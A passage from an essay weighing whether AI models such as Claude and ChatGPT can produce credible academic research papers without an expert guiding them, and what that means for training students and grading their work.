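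The political scientist Yascha Mounk went further than Heppler and used Claude to produce a whole political theory paper. It argued that the power of companies such as Google and OpenAI lies in shaping the conditions under which people form their beliefs. Mounk took the result as a sign of how much academic work AI can now do. A reader replied that he was underrating his own expertise. Mounk had known which journal to use as a model, picked the most promising of five topics that Claude suggested, and steered it towards John Stuart Mill's letters and away from the second chapter of *On Liberty*. The reader thought Mounk could not have done the same in an unfamiliar field, and saw "a crisis in training future experts".

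The reply is very close to Burke's position, and it is convincing about Mounk. A newcomer would have had to make each of those choices blindly. But it doesn't show what Claude would have written without Mounk's guidance, because nobody tried that. Another reader found the argument shallow and the famous names decorative, so the paper's quality was open to dispute even with an expert in charge.

Robin (2023), in *How ChatGPT changed my plans for the fall*, doubts that users need so much knowledge. He had assumed that only students who could write a good paper themselves could get one out of ChatGPT. After trying it, he decided that they only had to tell good work from bad, which "even the most struggling students can already do". He says that students who can't write a thesis statement can easily spot one in somebody else's essay.

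Robin is right that recognising quality is easier than producing it, which is a real difficulty for Burke, but his example concerns the form of an essay. A student can see that a paragraph has a thesis without knowing whether the thesis is true, or whether historians gave it up thirty years ago. Heppler makes a similar point about programming, where a novice who accepts whatever the model offers can't tell when it is wrong. Blevins got a working map without writing any code, but he knew the history well enough to judge what the map showed.

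### Whether better models weaken the claim

Asking good questions now takes less knowledge than Burke suggests. Mounk guided Claude through a series of choices, but Humphries pasted in an assignment and let Fable 5 pick the topic. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little prompting in the Chabot case. The assignment and the Chabot question both came from an expert, but any student who enrols in a course receives similar assignments.

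Burke's claim about experts still largely holds for judging the answers. Better models make fewer mistakes, and Humphries notes that users can now retrace an agent's steps, which makes its work easier to verify. But somebody still has to recognize when a correct paper is boilerplate or its question was not worth asking.

One of Burke's two fears about beginners is that they will rely on slop because they can't recognise it. Better models make this less of a worry, at least for people who can pay for them, because a beginner who trusts a paper with sound references is much less likely to be misled than one who trusted ChatGPT in 2023.

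The other fear is that beginners will never acquire the knowledge, and better models make this worse. In June 2025, Active History's *Relevance and Resistance* was already complaining that students used AI to write a two-day essay in two hours, and that this "obliterates" the process of thinking, research and writing. It relied on press reports about students rather than a study. But the incentive is clear, and it was weaker when the two-hour essay was likely to cite books that didn't exist. A student who can now get an A by pasting the assignment into an AI model has little reason to do the reading, unless the course rewards something other than the paper. Humphries, who is far more impressed by AI than Burke is, has concluded that the research paper no longer works as a way of grading students. He wants teachers to watch students frame a problem, weigh conflicting evidence and build an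 argument, with or without AI, but he admits that most universities lack the staff.
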